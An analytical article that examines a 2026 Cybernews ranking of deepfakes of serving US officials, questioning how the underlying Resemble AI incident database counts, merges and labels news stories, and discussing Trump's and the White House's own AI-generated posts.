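# The Cybernews count of deepfakes of US officials, and why Donald Trump came first

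## What Cybernews counted and what it found

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. In April 2026 Cybernews, a computer security news site, released a count of deepfakes involving serving US officials. It found 156 incidents over two years. President Donald Trump accounted for 90 of them, compared with 13 for Secretary of State Marco Rubio and 12 for Vice President JD Vance.

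Cybernews took its cases from a database that Resemble AI, a company that sells voice generation and deepfake detection, compiles from news stories. Each incident is one entry in that database, which may be a single picture, a campaign of many fake messages, or an episode that dozens of newspapers covered. The 156 incidents are therefore episodes that reached the news, and the number of fake clips of these people in circulation is surely much larger.

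### How people make deepfakes

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique, with "fake". It dates from 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user of that name posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in.

Many people still use "deepfake" to mean face swapping, and TechInformed (2024), a business technology site, describes deepfake video as AI superimposing. In the classic method, a neural network trains on many pictures of two people, an actor and the person to imitate. One part of the network learns to reduce any face to a compact description of its pose, expression and lighting. Another part learns to draw the imitated person's face from such a description. When the maker runs the actor's video through both parts, frame by frame, the network produces the imitated person's face with the actor's expressions, and software blends it back into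 the picture. A variant that takes less work starts from genuine footage of the person and redraws only the mouth to match a new soundtrack.

That soundtrack is often a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made from recordings of a particular person to imitate their voice. Cloning software is usually trained on thousands of speakers beforehand. From a sample of the new voice, sometimes less than a minute long, the software computes a set of numbers that capture what is distinctive about that voice, then uses them to read out whatever text the user types. Politicians are easy to clone because hours of their clear speech are public.

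People can also make deepfakes without any original footage. Developers add visual noise to captioned photographs and train image generators to remove it. To make a new picture, the generator starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's written description. Famous people appear in the captions so often that a name alone can be enough to produce a likeness. One well-known, wholly synthetic image shows Pope Francis in a designer coat. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to a March 2023 Reddit post. According to CSIS, many people who saw the image still do not realize it was synthetic.

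People who write about deepfakes disagree on whether a fake has to deceive anyone. Ferraro (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's committee on aging, applied the word only to realistic media "used maliciously as disinformation". The security company Surfshark, in *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026), requires only that a clip show people saying or doing things they never did. The choice of definition greatly changes how many political fakes count as deepfakes. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* describes "fanfakes", unrealistic pictures that flatter a politician as a superhero or an angel. Realistic, hostile fakes made up only 11.6% of its sample of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 election.

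Cybernews seems to have used the wide sense of "deepfake". The examples given with its figures include an AI picture of Trump as pope, which the White House released. Ferraro's definition would exclude that picture and probably many of Trump's other incidents, though fakes that make the news may well be nastier on average than fakes in general.

### The publisher

Cybernews belongs to Mediatech, a publishing company launched in 2019 and owned by Tesonet, a business group based in Vilnius, Lithuania. Tesonet (2025) calls Cybernews the best known of Mediatech's outlets. In *Tesonet's head of investments sees the group's future in Lithuania*, an interview by the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT, the executive Eglė Eidimtaitė said Mediatech had around 300 staff and had built a large business on affiliate marketing, in which a site earns a commission when a reader follows one of its links and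 buys something.

Tesonet also owns Nord Security and Surfshark. Both sell virtual private networks, which encrypt a customer's internet traffic and hide its origin, and Nord Security also sells protection against identity theft. Cybernews therefore has a commercial reason to publish numbers that make readers worry about their security, because its sister companies sell products those readers might buy. Resemble AI, which supplied the raw data, has a similar incentive because it sells tools that detect deepfakes. These interests are a reason to check what the companies counted before accepting the headline, though they aren't evidence that either company distorted the figures.

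Cybernews has had trouble with a headline number before. In June 2025 it announced the exposure of 16 billion login credentials and called it one of the largest data breaches in history. beSpacific's blog post *16 billion passwords exposed in record-breaking data breach* quotes the story at length. By Cybernews's own account, though, the total came from several collections of logins, most of them probably gathered by infostealers, which are malicious programs that copy saved passwords from people's computers. Hunt, in *That 16 Billion Password Story (AKA "Data Troll")*, used the story as an example of headlines "one-upping each other" on the number of passwords exposed. Hunt, who runs a service that tells people whether their logins have leaked, disputed what the total meant, but obtained data from the story and added it to that service, so the material was real.

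The deepfake count is much more modest, and anyone with access to Resemble AI's entries could in principle repeat it. It still raises the same sort of question about what one unit in the total stands for.

### The figures

The details of the count come from three press reports. Moore's *New report claims Trump is the most-deepfaked US politicans*, on the technology site TechRadar, gives the size of Resemble AI's database, over 2,000 cases, and its first date, 11 March 2024. The 156 incidents Cybernews counted are therefore less than 8% of the database. Compare the Cloud's *156 deepfakes of serving US officials recorded in two years* lists the groups of officials that Cybernews looked at. The Tampa Free Press' *The Digital Double* is the fullest account, and the only one with party totals and with separate rates for the Cabinet and the House of Representatives.

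| Official | Post in April 2026 | Party | Incidents | Share of 156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | President | Republican | 90 | 57.7% |
| Marco Rubio | Secretary of state | Republican | 13 | 8.3% |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Republican | 12 | 7.7% |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Representative, New York | Democrat | 9 | 5.8% |
| Amy Klobuchar | Senator, Minnesota | Democrat | 6 | 3.8% |
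| Hakeem Jeffries | House minority leader | Democrat | 5 | 3.2% |
| 17 other officials | Various | Both | 21 | 13.5% |

The last row is calculated by subtracting the rows above it from the published totals of 156 incidents and 23 affected officials, assuming each incident involves only one person. If 17 people account for 21 incidents, at least 13 of them appear exactly once.

The three outlets agree wherever they overlap, but this is weak confirmation because they were all relaying the same research. The Tampa Free Press also misdates one of Trump's posts to November 2026, which was still in the future, and calls Rubio a senator, though he left the Senate in January 2025. Its numbers are more consistent. Its 119 Republican incidents match the 76% that Compare the Cloud prints, and its percentages convert into whole numbers of people and incidents, as they should. A later SC Media brief,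 *Deepfake incidents targeting US officials rise*, is less reliable. It draws on the TechRadar article and adds a "significant rise" over the two years, but none of the press accounts gives yearly figures to compare.

Republicans account for 119 of the 156 incidents, but 90 of those involve Trump. Of the 66 incidents that don't involve him, 37 (56%) involve Democrats and 29 involve Republicans. The Tampa Free Press describes the distribution without the president as "much more even."

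That description depends on whether Rubio and Vance are excluded along with Trump. The two account for 25 of the 29 remaining Republican incidents. All other Republicans in the study, including the party's majorities in both chambers of Congress, account for four incidents, compared with 37 for Democrats. Democrats also outnumber Republicans among the 23 affected officials, although the incidents are concentrated on Trump. Those four incidents can involve at most four people, so including Trump, Rubio and Vance, at most seven of the officials are Republicans and at least 16 are Democrats.

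A simple explanation is that a party that holds the White House has its most famous members there, whereas the best-known Democrats of 2025 and 2026 were mostly members of Congress and governors. Republicans may also have made some of the fakes of Democrats. According to PolitiFact, the AI post that Trump's followers on Truth Social shared most in the first months of his second term was a fake video of Jeffries in a sombrero beside the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. The party totals are based on whose face or voice a fake used, so they don't show who made it or which party suffered more from hostile fakes.

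For the same reason, "targeted", the word most of the coverage uses, doesn't fit some of these incidents well. Moore writes that scammers pick highly recognizable figures to hook their victims, which sensibly explains fraudulent advertisements showing a politician's face. It cannot explain the pictures of Trump that Trump himself posted, which the same article mentions.

### Who the 602 officials are

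Cybernews examined 602 officials and found at least one incident for 23 of them, or 3.8%. The press accounts do not break down the 602. Compare the Cloud gives the groups: the president, the vice president, Cabinet members, governors and members of Congress. One reading of those groups produces the right total:

1 president + 1 vice president + 15 department heads + 50 governors + 100 senators + 435 representatives = 602

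This is an inference, but the numbers match exactly if "Cabinet" means the heads of the 15 executive departments and every seat in Congress counts as one official. They match only under those assumptions. The published Cabinet rate of one in five supports the inference, since it gives three people out of 15, including Rubio. The Tampa Free Press reports a rate of 1.6% for the House, which is seven of 435 members, including Ocasio-Cortez and Jeffries. Trump and Vance bring the total to 12. The other 11 affected officials must then be among the 150 senators and governors, a rate of about 7%.

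| Group | Posts | Officials with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| President and vice president | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Department heads | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Senators and governors | 150 | 11 | 7.3% |
| Representatives | 435 | 7 | 1.6% |

The rate falls as the offices become more numerous and their holders less well known. The Tampa Free Press concludes that a politician who is not a household name is currently unlikely to be the subject of a deepfake. That is plausible, though the counts are tiny (one more Cabinet secretary would lift that group from 20% to 27%). The data also cannot show whether people rarely make fakes of obscure representatives or journalists seldom write about them, which would keep them out of the database. The threshold for entry is low, as 81% of the incidents in Resemble AI's *2025 Deepfake Threat Report* had coverage from a single outlet. But a fake still needs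 that coverage, and far more outlets will be interested in a fake of the president than in one of an obscure representative.

If the reconstruction is right, the study leaves out much of the federal government. Presidents often give Cabinet rank to people who do not run a department, such as the White House chief of staff or the ambassador to the United Nations, but adding even one of them would push the total past 602. TheLIST would also exclude other White House staff, agency heads, generals, judges and official spokespeople, some of whom are attractive targets for imitation. *AI Tech Evolution Poses Rising Business and Political Risks*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes a video from a Russian account in which a fake State Department official calls a Russian city a legitimate target for Ukrainian airstrikes. A video like that is serious foreign disinformation, but Cybernews would count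 it only if the official were the secretary of state.

### What "currently serving" does to the ranking

Moore describes the people in the study as "currently-serving" officials, a restriction that has a large effect on who can appear in the ranking. As far as the press accounts show, Cybernews identified who held the 602 posts when it made the count, then included every incident in the database involving those people, whatever job they had when the fake appeared.

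The database begins on 11 March 2024, a little over ten months before Trump's second term began on 20 January 2025. Trump therefore held no public office for roughly two-fifths of the period, and he was a candidate until November. Fakes from the 2024 campaign count toward the 90, as do fakes from his presidency. The counts for Vance and Rubio also include fakes from those ten months, when both were senators for nearly the whole time.

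The rule excludes Joe Biden and Kamala Harris because neither was in office in April 2026, although they were president and vice president throughout the same ten months. In October 2024 TechInformed reported that Biden was among the ten people whom users of one AI video tool most often asked to fake. Of the five main figures in the 2024 election, three could still be counted: Trump, Vance, and Harris's running mate Tim Walz, who was still governor of Minnesota.

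If Cybernews had applied the same rule in December 2024, the study would have included Biden and Harris, along with Rubio and Vance, who were then senators, but not Trump. The ranking covers people who held office in April 2026 and includes earlier deepfakes of them, so it is not a record of attacks on the US government over two years.

None of the press accounts splits Trump's 90 incidents at the inauguration, so it is hard to say how many come from the campaign. The dates in the database would give only a rough split, because an entry can be dated months after the fake. Resemble AI's *Deepfake Database*, for example, has an entry dated 16 February 2026 for an impersonation of Rubio that took place in 2025. Trump would very probably still come first in a count that began with his second term, since the nearest rival has 13 incidents. The party totals depend more on the start date. The Republican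 figure of 119 includes ten months of campaign fakes of Trump, while the Democratic figure of 37 includes no fakes of the president and vice president then in office.

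## How news stories become incidents in the Resemble AI database

Cybernews counted entries in Resemble AI's database, so its ranking depends on which news stories Resemble AI found and how it grouped and labelled them. A fake video of Trump from April 2026 illustrates the process.

### From a Facebook video to an entry

The video appeared to show Trump walking unsteadily out of Walter Reed, the military hospital near Washington that treats presidents. It spread on Facebook from 19 to 21 April, and on 21 April the fact-checkers at PolitiFact confirmed that it was synthetic. *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Ahmed, 2026), Resemble AI's weekly selection of deepfake news, led with the video that week. Its author, Zohaib Ahmed, is the company's co-founder and chief executive. The Watchlist is separate from the database but draws on the same kind of story.

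Such a video can enter Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* only if an article about it reaches the company. Anyone can submit one through the database's web page. The company accepts only links to public articles and tells people not to upload private media or sexual content.

Resemble AI also gathers stories on its own. Its press release *Deepfakes Were an Enterprise Tech Problem; Now They Are Everyone's Problem* (2026) describes the database as "continuously maintained and deduplicated from global media coverage." On its public pages, the company doesn't explain how it searches that coverage, in which languages, or how many entries began as submissions. It emails what it calls the complete methodology to people who fill in a form for the full annual report.

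Someone at the company then reviews the story. Resemble AI promises to review every submission and calls its incidents "verified", but it doesn't say on its public pages what reviewers check. In the Walter Reed case, PolitiFact had already done the checking. When the only source is one short local story, "verified" may mean little more than that a reviewer read it.

The company's early lists suggest that review was loose. Resemble AI's *Q1 2025 Deepfake Incident Report* (Solberg, 2025) includes a flight attendant's discrimination lawsuit against Delta Airlines in its timeline of "major deepfake incidents", with no mention of a fake. The timeline in Resemble AI's *Q2 2025 Deepfake Incident Report* (2025) includes a legal brief with invented citations and a copyright suit by Disney and Universal. Some cases are harder to classify. A week after the Walter Reed video, Ahmed featured genuine security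 footage of a shooting that someone had sharpened with AI and posted as raw.

If five outlets cover the same video, Resemble AI should merge their stories into one incident with five reports, one for each story. The company says it removes duplicates, but its public pages give no rule for doing so. Merging is harder when a clip returns months later with a new caption, or when one account posts twenty clips in a week. A single item in the quarterly timelines can cover many deepfakes. One covers 73 AI-generated videos about Singapore's election that the Singaporean broadcaster CNA found in five days, and another covers schoolboys in seven US states who used "nudify" apps on pictures of their classmates.

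The last step is labelling. Ahmed labelled the Walter Reed video as political, as an attack and as a video. Each incident in the database has an attack type, a target, a victim, a medium and a grade for the severity of its impact. Resemble AI publishes the categories, but its open pages don't include instructions for choosing between them.

Adding a news story to the database seems to take weeks. In late 2026 the database page showed one incident for the previous 30 days, 99% fewer than in the 30 days before that. Deepfakes hadn't stopped, so Resemble AI presumably adds entries late or in batches. Cybernews may therefore have missed some fakes from the weeks just before its count.

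### What the database holds and what the company sells

By late 2026 the database had grown to 2,567 incidents, drawn from about 5,100 news stories worldwide. Video accounts for 39% of the incidents, still images for 35% and audio for 19%. Resemble AI has widened the database's scope to include harm done by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, but 99% of the incidents still involve synthetic media.

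| Attack type | Incidents | Victim is a public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and reputation | 807 | 418 |
| Political disinformation | 510 | 247 |
| Consumer fraud | 473 | 26 |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | 297 | 129 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 256 | 8 |
| Corporate fraud | 215 | 6 |
| Other | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 2,567 | 834 |

Most fakes of US officials probably fall under the first two types. In the annual report, "brand and reputation" covers fake endorsements, impersonation and defamation. A fake of a politician could reasonably fit either that type or political disinformation, so neither row measures political deepfakes well.

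Resemble AI began in 2019 as a maker of synthetic voices. Since Cybernews made its count, the company has stopped selling voice generation and now works only on detection, according to an October 2026 post reproduced in Releasebot's *Resemble Release Notes* (2026). Its products now include software that checks faces and voices during Microsoft Teams calls, a plugin for checking files, and a tool for website owners that detects whether a visitor is a person or an AI agent.

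The company uses the incident counts to help sell these products. When it announced $13 million in new investment, Resemble AI (2025) predicted that governments would require deepfake detection on official video calls and valued that market at over $500 million. A footnote to the prediction cites 656 political incidents in 2025 from the company's own data.

### Target and victim

The database distinguishes between a deepfake's target and its victim, which news stories often confuse. According to Voronoi (2026), a site for data graphics, the target is the person whose likeness the fake uses, and the victim is whoever is harmed. If a scammer clones Trump's voice to sell worthless coins, Trump is the target and the buyer is the victim. In the Walter Reed video, Trump is clearly the target, but the victim could be Trump or the members of the public it misled. Resemble AI's staff have used both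 answers for political disinformation, recording a public figure as the victim in 247 incidents and the general public in 145.

Public figures are the target in about 1,200 incidents and the victim in 834, so in more than 300 incidents someone used a public figure's likeness and harmed somebody else. Consumer fraud probably explains much of that gap. Only 26 of the 473 consumer fraud incidents have a public figure as the victim, and Voronoi describes famous people as bait in such schemes.

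A ranking of whose face or voice people fake should use the target label. Cybernews most likely used it, though press accounts of its study don't include this detail. The choice matters when a fake shows several people. In July 2025 Trump shared a fake video of FBI agents arresting Barack Obama in the Oval Office while Trump looks on. Resemble AI's *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) includes it among the quarter's major incidents. Obama is the obvious target, but Trump appears in the video and posted it. If Cybernews searched the entries for officials' names, the video would count toward Trump's 90 incidents. If it used the target label, the video would count only if Resemble AI recorded Trump as a target.

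### What press coverage lets in

A fake that no journalist writes about cannot enter the database. Resemble AI acknowledges in its quarterly reports that many incidents probably go unreported. It adds in its annual report that corporate fraud often becomes public only through an insider or a whistleblower, because companies try to keep it quiet.

Of the 1,567 incidents in Resemble AI's *2025 Deepfake Threat Report*, roughly 1,270 (81%) were reported by only one outlet. Any of these would be missing from the data if one editor had run a different story. Coverage of the rest was very uneven. The year's incidents came from 3,253 news stories, and only 54 incidents had five or more sources. If each source means one story, those 54 incidents account for at least 1,000 stories, an average of 18 or more each. These heavily covered incidents could inflate a count if stories about the same episode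 were not merged correctly.

A hypothetical example separates the effect of coverage from the effect of duplicates. Suppose people make 100 deepfakes of each of two governors, Adams and Baker. Adams is famous and gets 30 news stories about these fakes, while Baker gets three. Suppose first that every story covers a different fake. Adams then has 30 incidents and Baker has three, although people faked them equally often. Removing duplicates can't correct this gap, because there are none, and the other 97 fakes of Baker never reached the press.

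In the second version, journalists cover three fakes of each governor, but write ten stories about each fake of Adams and one about each fake of Baker, so the totals are still 30 stories and three. If the database merges all stories about the same fake, it records three incidents for each governor, which happens to be the right ratio. Without any merging, it records 30 for Adams and three for Baker.

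Real data will mix the two versions, because fame makes a first story more likely and also brings more stories after it. Merging duplicate stories well can remove the second advantage but not the first. The high share of single-outlet incidents suggests that obscure fakes sometimes get in, but no one can measure the first advantage without a count of the fakes that nobody covered.

### How many incidents were there in 2025?

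Resemble AI has published several totals for 2025, and they are hard to reconcile.

| Figure published | Period covered | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | First quarter | 163 |
| July 2025 | First quarter, restated | 345 |
| July 2025 | Second quarter | 487 |
| October 2025 | Third quarter | 2,031 |
| December 2025 | 2025 to date | Nearly 8,000 (implied) |
| March 2026 | Whole year | 1,567 |
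| Late 2026 | Roughly December 2024 to December 2025 | About 1,000 (implied) |

Two of these totals are calculated from other published figures. In its December announcement, Resemble AI said that 363 business incidents made up 4.6% of the year's total, which implies a total of almost 7,900. In late 2026, the database page showed about 1,600 incidents for the latest 365 days, 57% more than for the previous 365 days, which implies about 1,000 for the earlier period.

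The third-quarter count is the most obvious problem. Resemble AI described its 2,031 incidents for that quarter as "unique", yet its annual report has only 1,567 for all four quarters. The company also counted 980 business incidents in the third quarter, but in December it reported only 363 for the whole year. Definitions may have changed between the two publications, but the business category is not a stable measure.

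The quarterly totals may have counted news stories, but this doesn't fully explain the numbers. With the restated first-quarter figure, the first three quarters add up to 2,863, which is much closer to the year's 3,253 stories than to its 1,567 incidents. That would leave only 390 stories for the fourth quarter, though, about 80% fewer than in the third. Surfshark, which combined Resemble AI's data with two other collections, found no such drop, with 319 of its 970 incidents for 2025 in the fourth quarter.

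The company's material gives more direct evidence that the same episodes came up repeatedly. Solberg's timeline for March 2025 includes a Europol operation against AI-generated child abuse images, with 273 suspects across 19 countries. The third-quarter timeline lists an operation in July with the same number of suspects and countries. The first-quarter timeline includes a fake video of Trump that someone played on screens at the US housing department in February 2025, and the second-quarter report analyses it again. These repeats don't prove that the company counted the cases twice, because it can fairly discuss an old case in a new report.

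Resemble AI stated in the March 2026 press release that the average corporate deepfake incident "remained in the news cycle for 3.5 years". An episode that began in 2025 could not have lasted that long by March 2026. Unless the figure is a mistake, some of the incidents behind it must be much older episodes that journalists were still mentioning. A database that dates entries by news coverage can therefore make an old fake look recent.

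Surfshark's total is a rough outside check on Resemble AI's. Surfshark merged three collections and still ended with 970 incidents for 2025, 38% fewer than Resemble AI alone had in its annual report. Surfshark included only fake video, images and audio, but text makes up just 5% of Resemble AI's database, so leaving it out can't explain much of the difference. Surfshark's researchers probably merged or rejected many entries, or worked from a version that Resemble AI had already trimmed. The database page implied roughly 1,000 incidents for nearly the same period, which fits the second possibility.

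Totals for past years can also grow. Surfshark's *Deepfake fraud caused financial losses nearing $900 million*, an earlier analysis that used two of the three collections, gives 150 incidents for 2024, while the later analysis gives 399. The added source explains some of the increase, and people may also have added old cases to the collections. Someone who repeats a count from such a database a few months later, including Cybernews's count, might get a different number.

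Other databases also have to group stories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, gives the number of reports beside each incident on its *Donald Trump* page, so a reader can distinguish a heavily covered episode from several separate ones. Grouping can also include too much. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, monitors AI incidents as well. Its page *AI Deepfakes Used to Impersonate Marco Rubio in Political Scams* (2025) included a profile of a researcher who develops detection tools, although that article described no new fake.

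The fraud losses in Resemble AI's annual report don't add up either. The company put total documented losses in 2025 at $1.28 billion, but its figures for consumer fraud ($1.34 billion) and corporate fraud ($74.9 million) sum to about $1.41 billion, some $135 million more. A single case accounts for $700 million of the consumer losses, so counting one or two large cases differently could explain the gap. Cybernews's ranking doesn't use the losses, but the error is a reason to doubt how carefully Resemble AI checked its published figures.

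### Ten Rubios in one quarter

These problems matter most for the officials ranked below Trump, because their totals are small. Resemble AI's third-quarter report listed the public figures with the most incidents. Three of them also appear in Cybernews's ranking, which covers about two years.

| Official | Third quarter of 2025 (Resemble AI) | Two years (Cybernews) | Quarter as share of two years |
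|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 13 | 90 | 14% |
| Marco Rubio | 10 | 13 | 77% |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 7 | 9 | 78% |

Close to an eighth of Trump's incidents fell in one summer quarter, about what would be expected if they were spread evenly over two years. Rubio and Ocasio-Cortez appear to have had more than three-quarters of their incidents in the same three months. Both were at the center of widely covered episodes that summer. An impostor used a clone of Rubio's voice on the messaging app Signal, and a fake video showed Ocasio-Cortez attacking a jeans advert.

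Resemble AI may have counted several stories about the same episode as separate incidents, and Cybernews may have included those duplicates in its count. In the extreme case, all ten of Rubio's third-quarter entries would be about the Signal episode, and his 13 incidents would come down to four episodes. The same reasoning would reduce Ocasio-Cortez's nine incidents to three.

This is only one reading of the numbers. Cybernews made its count after the annual report came out, and may have used a version in which Resemble AI had already merged the duplicates. In that case, Trump's 13 incidents could be 13 different episodes, and the resemblance to the quarterly figures would be partly a coincidence. Thirteen is also low for a count of unmerged stories, since the fake arrest of Obama alone should have produced more coverage than that. But the database's February 2026 entry for a 2025 impersonation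 of Rubio suggests that late stories about old episodes could still become separate entries. Settling this would require the individual entries behind Cybernews's totals.

Trump would lead even if all 90 of his incidents were unmerged stories. The annual report has about two stories for every incident, so merging at that average rate would leave him with about 43, more than three times Rubio's 13, even if Rubio's count were not reduced. The order of the officials below Trump is much less certain, because removing one duplicate from Rubio's count would put him level with Vance.

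## AI images of Trump posted by Trump and the White House

Duplicate entries are one reason to doubt the size of Trump's total, and another is that he published some of the fakes himself. According to the Tampa Free Press, Cybernews noted that his numbers are unusual because he often shares deepfakes of himself. Its examples were pictures of him as pope and with a "TRUMP 2028" sign. If many of the 90 incidents are like these, his lead partly reflects his own social media habits.

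A fake is self-posted if it appears on an account belonging to the person it shows or to that person's office, even if someone else made it. Supporters made at least some of the fakes that Trump has shared.

### Five posts from 2025

On Friday 2 May 2025, Trump's account on Truth Social, his media company's social network, posted a picture of him in white papal robes and a mitre. The White House reposted it on X shortly afterwards (MPR News, 2025). Pope Francis had died less than two weeks earlier, and Trump had joked to reporters that he would like the job. The New York State Catholic Conference told him, "Do not mock us." Timothy Dolan, the archbishop of New York, who is friendly with Trump, said the picture "wasn't good". According to CBS News' *President Trump shares AI-generated photo of himself dressed as pope* (2025), Trump replied that the critics couldn't take a joke and that he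 "had nothing to do with" the picture. He said that somebody else had made it and that his wife thought it was cute.

The video of Barack Obama's arrest followed on 20 July. It runs for 1 minute 26 seconds and, according to the German broadcaster DW, opens with genuine clips of Obama and other Democrats saying that no one is above the law. A cartoon frog in clown makeup then honks its nose. The AI scenes that follow show FBI agents handcuffing Obama in the Oval Office while Trump grins nearby, and Obama behind bars in an orange jumpsuit. SAN's *Trump posts AI-generated video of Obama's arrest amid Gabbard's claims* traces the video to a Trump supporter on TikTok. Trump shared it after Tulsi Gabbard, his director of national intelligence, accused the Obama administration of a "treasonous conspiracy" against him. Critics particularly objected to the lack of a disclaimer, according to NDTV's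 *Donald Trump Posts AI Video Of Barack Obama's Arrest*.

Medbeds are imaginary hospital beds that some conspiracy theorists believe can cure any disease and, as DW explains, even regrow lost limbs. At 10:19 pm on 27 September, according to the time stamp in PetaPixel's *President Trump Deletes AI-Generated News Report About 'Medbeds'* (2025), Trump's account posted what looked like a Fox News segment about them, with his daughter-in-law Lara Trump as the host. In it, a synthetic Trump promises every American a "medbed card" that guarantees access to new hospitals. Liptak and O'Sullivan reported for CNN, in *Trump shares apparent AI video promoting 'medbed' conspiracy theory*, that Fox never broadcast any such segment. The account later deleted the video without explanation.

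On 18 October, the day of the nationwide "No Kings" protests against him, Trump posted a video of himself in a crown, flying a fighter jet with "King Trump" written on it. The jet dumps what appears to be excrement on crowds of protesters while Kenny Loggins's "Danger Zone" plays. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the president was using satire to make a point.

Trump next posted the "TRUMP 2028" picture, which Firstpost's *Trump fuels 2028 buzz with AI image hinting at third-term bid* (2025) dates to 28 November. It shows him holding a blue sign that reads "TRUMP 2028, YES!", and he captioned it "TRUMPLICANS!" The Constitution's 22nd Amendment limits presidents to two elected terms, so the picture revived an argument about whether he wants a third. NDTV's *'Trump 2028, Yes'* (2025) notes that the slogan was already on merchandise. A genuine photograph of him with such a sign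 would have looked much the same.

### Fewer excuses and many more pictures in 2026

Trump's most damaging AI post of 2026 showed Barack and Michelle Obama, not Trump himself. On the night of 5 February, his account shared a minute-long video of conspiracy theories about the 2020 election that ended with a clip of the Obamas' faces on apes. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters to stop the "fake outrage" and said the clip came from a meme that showed Trump as king of the jungle and Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*. But the version Trump shared had only the Obamas in it, according to The Pulse of NH's *White House takes down racist video shared by Trump about Obamas*. Civil rights leaders and senior Republican senators condemned the post, according to Fortune (2026), and it came down after roughly 12 hours. The White House then said a staffer had posted it by mistake.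 Trump refused to apologize and told reporters, "I didn't make a mistake," according to WYSU's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026).

On 12 April, shortly before Cybernews released its count, Trump posted a picture of himself in a biblical robe. Light streams from his fingers as he lays hands on a man in bed, and eagles and an American flag fill the sky. Some of his evangelical supporters objected that he was comparing himself to Christ, and the post disappeared the next morning. Trump said, "I did post it, and I thought it was me as a doctor" (Weissert, Boak and Winfield, 2026, *Trump refuses to apologize to the Pope*).

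Trump disowned the pope picture, his office blamed a staffer for the Obama clip, and he took responsibility for the picture of himself as a healer. Outsiders can seldom check these explanations. The Irish Times' *Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, found it unclear how much of the feed Trump writes or posts himself. His executive assistant, Natalie Harp, often brings him printed drafts, some of them adapted from other people's posts. The label "self-posted" therefore identifies the account that published a fake but doesn't show whether Trump looked at it first.

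The same investigation found at least 75 AI posts on Trump's account in 2026, up to about 21 May. Of these, 57 came in the first three weeks of May, eight in April and ten in the first three months of the year. On 9 May he posted a picture of himself watching warships burn and, nine seconds later, a caricature of Illinois governor JB Pritzker surrounded by fast food. More pictures followed over the next 16 minutes. On 26 July he posted over 40 AI pictures within a few hours, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026). Forster (2026), in *Trump, 80, Slips Into AI Fantasy in 37-Post Spree*, describes a similar spree on 6 September, also a Sunday.

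These bulk posts came too late for Cybernews's count, but they would complicate any repeat of it. The pictures posted on Sunday 26 July would add one incident if Resemble AI recorded them together, but nearly half as many as Trump accumulated in two years if it recorded each one separately.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has one entry for the medbed video, *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Trump Spreads MedBed Conspiracy Theory* (2025), and another for Trump's AI posts in general, *Trump Administration Uses AI-Generated Deepfakes for Political Disinformation*. The second entry's 22 articles are mostly versions of one story that the news agency AFP sent out in November 2025. That story also discusses the medbed video.

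### The defence of "banger memes"

PolitiFact's *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025) counted 36 AI posts on Trump's Truth Social account between his 2025 inauguration and 23 October. Of these, 21 glorified Trump or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents, and three promoted his position on an issue. One of those three, posted while critics were attacking him for accepting a luxury jet from Qatar, shows the Statue of Liberty wearing a sign that reads "gift from a foreign nation". The posts became more frequent during the year, and 15 of the 36 came after 2 September. The White House had also made at least 14 AI posts on its X account.

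Trump's hostile posts can also add to his opponents' totals in the Cybernews ranking. Besides the video of Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero, Tuquero lists a picture of Senator Adam Schiff in handcuffs, a video of Pritzker as a sumo wrestler and several attacks on Representative Nancy Pelosi. All four were officials Cybernews could count.

The White House usually defends the posts as jokes. "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes," it wrote on X in July 2025. Asked about the meaning of the medbed video, Leavitt said that Trump likes to share memes and repost things he sees. The Associated Press gave this defence some support when it called the AI portraits of Trump "self-evident in their fictitiousness", as quoted by the watchdog group Media Matters. Many supporters think the exaggeration is meant to provoke critics, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump floods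 Truth Social with AI images targeting Iran*. Joshua Tucker, who studies social media and politics at New York University, takes a similar view without approving of the posts. He describes them in The Standard's *Trump deepfakes glorify himself, trash rivals* (2025) as "campaigning through trolling" more than an attempt to make people believe the scenes are real.

Critics answer that some people do believe the images are real. AFP's reporters found users asking in the comments whether the pictures were authentic. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher at Rutgers University, told PolitiFact that the joke defence is convenient because the president can get attention with a video and call it parody if anyone asks. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told the Financial Times that a realistic fake can change how people see someone even after they learn it is fake.

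Some researchers call AI material that promotes a candidate a "softfake", which makes it sound fairly harmless. Pawelec and Łabuz reject the term because such material can also deceive and manipulate voters, and because they think a gentle name could make the public and lawmakers indifferent to it.

The joke defence is strongest for the fighter jet, since nobody could think the flight took place. It is much weaker for the medbed video, because some people already believe in medbeds and the clip looked like a news report. I think it fails for a picture that the White House posted in January 2026.

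The picture shows Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, during her arrest. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, posted the original photograph before the White House account posted a version altered to show Levy Armstrong crying. Nothing in the image marks it as a joke, but when people complained, Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote that the "memes will continue".

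David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said that calling the picture a meme was presumably meant to shield the White House from criticism for posting manipulated media. *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) also quotes Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team. Henry said that people who spend their lives online would recognize a meme at once. He came close to conceding the critics' point when he added that their grandparents might not understand it but would ask younger relatives about it "because it looks real". Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, argued that a government has a duty to publish accurate information and loses trust when it posts such content.

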